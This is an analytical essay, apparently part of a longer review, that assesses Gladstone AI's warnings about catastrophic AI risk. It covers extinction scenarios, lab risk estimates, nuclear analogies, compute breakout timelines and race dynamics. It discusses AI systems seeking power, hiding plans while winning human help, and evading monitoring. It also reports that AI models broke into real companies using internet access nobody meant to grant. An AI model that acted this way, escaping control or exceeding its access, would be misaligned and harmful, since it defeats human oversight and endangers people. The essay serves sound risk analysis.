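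METR, an independent evaluation group, published a review of that assessment in October 2026 (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

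This is probably the best current support for the survey's position. Harris and colleagues claimed that the danger would begin above some unknown level of capability, not that the models of 2023 could escape control. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models become more capable.

### How capable is too capable?

Nobody knows where that level is, but the action plan included an example of how a regulator might sort models into tiers by the number of operations used to train them. Models above 10^25 operations, including GPT-4, fell into a class too risky to build. That line was much too low as a judgment about which models were too dangerous to exist. Companies have since trained far larger models, and more than a billion people now use AI.

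Edouard Harris replied to critics that the numbers only illustrated how to calculate consistent thresholds, and that he expected any specific number to go out of date quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whose review prompted the reply, accepted the correction but warned that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. He thought examples should be close to what one would actually choose. That seems fair. Although the tiers weren't a recommendation, they suggest that the authors considered a ban at GPT-4's level reasonable enough to publish.

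The safe use of larger models is strong evidence that GPT-4 was not too dangerous to build, but weaker evidence about future models. In an interview with TIME, Edouard Harris compared the situation to Russian roulette: "we pulled the trigger, and hey, we're fine, so let's pull the trigger again."

If each new generation of models had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the world would have only a 3% chance of getting through five generations. If the chance were 1%, it would have a 95% chance. Five generations without a catastrophe would therefore be strong evidence that the risk isn't very high, but would hardly help rule out a small one. The risk may also rise with each generation, because each is more capable than the last.

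Gladstone AI expected the most dangerous systems fairly soon. In the survey, Harris and colleagues reported that executives and researchers at the top labs considered AGI plausible within five years, and the action plan gave the labs' date as 2028. That date is two years away and looks less far-fetched than it did in 2023. In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), so they evidently take the prospect seriously.

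However, the research group Epoch AI found in the same month that none of six recent models did any task drawn from the group's own work to the standard it expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The plan's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform people in every important domain. A system that was good enough at hacking and deception could become hard to contain before it met that definition.

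### Giving up control voluntarily

Mowshowitz agreed with the action plan that alignment failure could lead to loss of control, but thought it left out another route. Even if developers solved alignment, competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to AI. Some would deliberately build systems that seek power, because such systems would make more money or win more often. He thought it unnatural for a more capable and persuasive system to stay under the control of a less capable one indefinitely.

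The survey lists a version of this risk, the gradual loss of human agency, as one that can't be ruled out, but sets it aside to focus on weaponization and alignment failure, which it treats as already happening. That leaves a significant gap, because this route avoids most of the objections to the survey's main argument. It doesn't depend on Turner's theorem or on any system resisting shutdown. People could still turn the systems off, but doing so would become too expensive. Even the grid scenario starts this way, with the operators giving their AI access to email and the web because it improves the forecasts.

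## The extinction framing and the comparison with nuclear weapons

The action plan's best-known phrase, "extinction-level threat to the human species", describes a worst case. TIME and Egan both include that qualifier in their articles, but neither headline does, so someone who read only the headlines could easily think the authors expected extinction.

The phrase does not appear in the executive summary. Apart from a title in the bibliography, the summary mentions extinction only in the footnote that defines catastrophic risk, as the upper end of a range. The footnote gives no lower end, so Harris and colleagues could use the same term for human extinction and for an attack that killed a few thousand people. Good evidence for the risk of such an attack would be only weak evidence for the risk of extinction.

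### From mass death to extinction

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. In 2025 RAND, a think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether an AI could do it. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove itself wrong. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

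The nuclear weapons to which the action plan compares AI would probably not kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone because people are too spread out, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease might be enough to cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Leaving only 5,000 survivors would require a death rate of about 99.99994%. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost that lethal, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. The other plausible route was to manufacture a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide, which would make the whole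 Earth uninhabitable.

In each case the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help while hiding the plan, and the ability to carry on after society collapsed.

Gladstone's account of weaponization covers little of what extinction would require. In the survey, Harris and colleagues describe AI helping people design and carry out a catastrophic biological attack, but not how the attack would reach people in isolation. A human attacker would also have to want everyone dead and keep hunting for survivors while running out of supplies.

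Gladstone's account of loss of control comes closer to describing extinction. It argues that if a power-seeking system gathers resources "at an arbitrary scale", enormous physical damage is bound to follow, even if the system never aims at it. People would die much as animals die when a forest is cleared for farmland, without being targeted. But the argument depends heavily on "arbitrary scale". A system that sought or could obtain only limited resources would do limited damage. The survey's worked example, an electrical-grid controller, ends with plans for a blackout, which falls far short of extinction.

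Vermeer writes that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. That doesn't quite contradict the side-effect argument, because his team studied how an AI might exploit three known threats, not what it might do to the planet over centuries if nobody could stop it. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI with control over humanity could take as long as it liked and could order some people to kill others. This is probably right, but it assumes the AI has already taken over. The extinction claim is therefore no stronger than the survey's case that AI systems will seek power and get it.

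### The estimates from inside the labs

The lab employees guessed that the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 was between 4% and 20%. These are not probabilities of extinction, because many smaller events would fit that description. Mowshowitz asks in *On the Gladstone Report* whether an AI effort that swung a presidential election would count. He thought the low end was reasonable for a disaster by Anthropic's definition, which requires at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. He would have called the numbers "crazy high" as estimates of existential risk in a single year.

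Gladstone AI was fairly open about the weaknesses of its estimates. According to Egan, the plan described them as informal and probably subject to significant bias. Krietzberg reported in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* that one of the Harris brothers later wrote that they had asked only five to ten people. Harris called the 20% figure slightly anomalous, but added that the people working on the most advanced systems had given higher numbers in every case. In a group that small, the pattern could come from two or three people.

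As far as anyone knows, no such incident happened in 2024, but this tells us very little about who was right. The chance of a year without an incident was 96% on the low estimate and 80% on the high one, so someone who started the year thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should have ended it about 55% confident in the low one. Three years without an incident, at constant risk, would have raised that to only about 63%, and the risk has probably not been constant, since the models have become much more capable.

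### What larger surveys found

The best-known survey that does cover extinction is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues, who questioned 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other participants estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. This narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording of the question clearly affected the answers a lot.

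A forecasting tournament in 2022 compared the predictions of AI specialists with those of "superforecasters", generalists who had done well at earlier predictions. The median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups argued for months, and their estimates still differed by a factor of about eight.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% within three decades, according to Egan. Vermeer gives 0 to 10% by 2100 as the usual range of forecasts and doubts that such numbers are very useful for policy. These forecasts show that concern about extinction is common among people who know the field, but not that anyone knows how to calculate the risk.

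### Reasons for doubt

The action plan cites Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as prominent researchers who rate existential risk very low, then cites other researchers who disagree. Mowshowitz fairly dismissed this as "dueling arguments from authority". The survey contains a better exchange on this disagreement.

LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, argued that a machine built solely to neutralize a dangerous AI would defeat it, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. Harris and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to build a reliably good defender, and that the first AGI might be months ahead of any rival. The second point looks weaker now that several labs are close together. But a defender with the same flaw as the attacker would offer little protection, so LeCun's argument still depends on some progress on alignment.

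Ng, who once led Google Brain, accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to win laws against their open-source competitors. Harris and colleagues concede that the labs have this incentive. They point out that Hinton left Google to speak freely, that many worried academics gain nothing from such laws, and that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was raising concerns before 2014. They add that a government might nationalize the labs if it really believed the warnings. These points are a good answer to the charge that the whole concern is a lobbying campaign, but neither side's motives show whether the danger is real.

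David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". He approved of much of the plan, including its proposals on supply-chain security, but thought AGI was still a long way off. In 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* argued similarly, citing the disappointing performance of GPT-4.5. Progress since then has made that argument outdated.

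Krietzberg also reports that the full plan admits there is no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave dangerously, or that it would behave safely. The plan therefore relies on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, an approach it acknowledges has "significant limitations". The break-ins by AI models in 2026 make misbehavior by capable systems easier to believe, but people could still switch those systems off.

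*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a skeptical case that doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They expect AI to keep improving but to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly and are cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. They also separate intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system can do little harm if people limit what it controls through audits, monitoring and restricted access, even if alignment remains unsolved. They want governments to make society more resilient, and they worry that keeping AI in a few hands would create single points of failure.

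This fits well with RAND's finding that an AI would need control of physical systems, but it is less reassuring about access that nobody meant to grant. The Claude models, for example, broke into real companies using internet access that no institution had slowly decided to trust them with.

Harris and colleagues argue in the executive summary that the "severity, uncertainty, and irreversibility" of the risks call for a wide margin of safety, though they don't claim to know the odds. Simple arithmetic partly supports this argument. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity amounts to about 8 million expected deaths, which would justify very expensive precautions even without a risk of extinction. Irreversibility matters too, because people normally make technologies safe by learning from accidents.

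But severity alone could justify almost any measure, so the argument also needs an estimate of how likely the disaster is and of the downsides of preventing it. The Action Plan partly acknowledges this by listing harm to innovation among its challenges, and Egan reports Gladstone's warning that regulation could prove harmful if AGI develops more slowly than expected. Vermeer thinks AI could cause human extinction but rejects shutting AI down to avoid it. He prefers measures that would be useful anyway, such as safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance.

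### What AI has in common with nuclear weapons

The comparison with nuclear weapons is mostly about politics, not explosive force. Harris and colleagues write that advanced AI could destabilize the world "in ways reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons". They fear that countries will race to build their own systems, making fatal accidents, war and escalation more likely.

The nuclear precedent supports this worry. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* notes that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. The United States had built the bomb first, but the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever before. An AI race would be harder to slow because companies make money from AI at every stage, while nuclear warheads had no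 consumer market.

The plan's proposed International AI Agency would monitor and verify compliance with safeguards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear programs. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that earlier risks from biotechnology and nuclear technology were precedents for bold action. But verification would be harder for AI because a trained model is a file that someone can copy and hide. Mowshowitz notes that the plan lists reliable verification as an open problem. He also asks why China would agree to a system in which the United States and its allies control the supply of chips.

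In the comparison, chips are the equivalent of enriched uranium. They are expensive, very hard to make and available from only a few suppliers. In a passage quoted by TIME, the Action Plan suggests that controlling their spread may be the "most important requirement" for long-term safety from AI. It proposes tying export licenses to technology on the chips that could detect large training runs. It also warns that too much regulation could strengthen foreign chipmakers and cause the United States to lose its influence.

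The analogy no longer holds once training is finished. Every bomb needs its own uranium, but the same chips can train one model after another, and copying a finished model costs almost nothing. In the survey, Harris and colleagues also argue that cheap fine-tuning makes AI a more complex danger than other weapons of mass destruction, and they suggest thinking of future models as platforms from which people could develop a range of weapons. Their evidence that fine-tuning can add dangerous skills is thin, but the basic contrast is sound, because a thief can't turn a stolen warhead into a different kind of weapon for a few hundred dollars.

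### Breakout timelines

In nuclear policy, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The action plan applies the idea to training AI systems from scratch. Its example rules are meant to produce a breakout time of 18 months for a GPT-4 equivalent, under worst-case assumptions.

The calculation divides the computing a model needs by the speed of the available chips. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4. Eighteen months is about 47 million seconds, so the actor would need roughly 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in early 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 per second if training uses 40% of its rated speed, so the actor would need about 1,100 of them. Meta alone was then planning to have 350,000, which could train the model in under two days at the same efficiency.

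So the rule would mean keeping every unlicensed actor below about 1,100 of these chips, and that number would not stay safe for long. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third each year:

| Years after the rule begins | Time to train a GPT-4 equivalent on 1,100 chips | Chips that would still take 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18 months | 1,100 |
| 1 | 6 months | 370 |
| 2 | 2 months | 120 |
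| 3 | about 20 days | 40 |

The threefold rate is an assumption, but slower, steady improvement leads to the same problem later. A regulator would have to keep tightening the limit until it covered ordinary businesses and university departments.

Gladstone's Action Plan acknowledges, in a passage quoted by TIME, that it "could ultimately become impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling computing power. It suggests that a new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but concedes that this might hurt the American AI industry and prove unfeasible. According to Mowshowitz, the projects it raises concerns about include Auto-GPT, open-source software that lets language models work as agents. It's hard to see how an agency could keep ideas like that from spreading. Commenters on his review added that a legal limit on computing power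 would push researchers to make algorithms more efficient, which would weaken the limit faster.

An actor with a fixed number of chips would still fall behind the leading labs, whose training runs were growing about fourfold a year according to the survey. Falling behind matters much less for the danger of bioweapons than for that of a rival's military advantage, because a model that can help design a bioweapon doesn't become safer when better models appear. The timeline also covers only training from scratch, and the breakout time is close to zero for someone who steals a model or downloads an open one.

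### Racing or cooperating

In the survey, Harris and colleagues recommend framing international talks around alignment because they expect the shared danger of misaligned AI to encourage cooperation, and fear of AI weapons to encourage an arms race.

This is only partly convincing. A country that stops alone falls behind and is still in danger, because its rival may lose control of its own system. The shared risk gives both countries a reason to stop together, but only if each believes in the risk and can check that the other has stopped.

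In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, give a different reason for restraint. Fortune (2025) summarizes their approach as deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. They compare the situation to mutually assured destruction and warn that an American attempt to monopolize superintelligence could provoke a preemptive strike by China, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against Manhattan Project-style super intelligent AI race*. On this view, fear of AI as a weapon can hold countries back, which the survey's contrast doesn't allow for. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, this kind relies on the threat of sabotage before a rival finishes developing superintelligence. Each side would therefore need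 to know how close the other was.

Gladstone's own work later moved toward racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than people at all tasks. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) studied how the United States could build it in a secure, government-backed project. They wrote that "the race to superintelligence is already on" and that the winner might gain a permanent advantage. They still drew on the nuclear comparison, but the emphasis shifted from treaties and inspectors to a possible Manhattan Project, with a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. They also wanted the project to help disrupt similar efforts by adversaries.

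The brothers still worried about loss of control. They warned that superintelligence might be impossible to control and that, if so, this should be a huge factor in American strategy. But they weighed this risk against an "imperative for speed", because they thought a world in which China built it first would be far worse than the cost of the project.

Some of Harris and Harris's findings support the deterrence argument. A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of an AI data center worth about $2 billion, and the site's head of security expected repairs to take at least six months. If sabotage is that cheap, neither country can count on finishing a superintelligence project against the other's wishes. They concluded that the United States should harden its data centers and make attacks traceable enough that it could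 threaten retaliation. But successful hardening would weaken the threat of sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on to keep both sides from racing.
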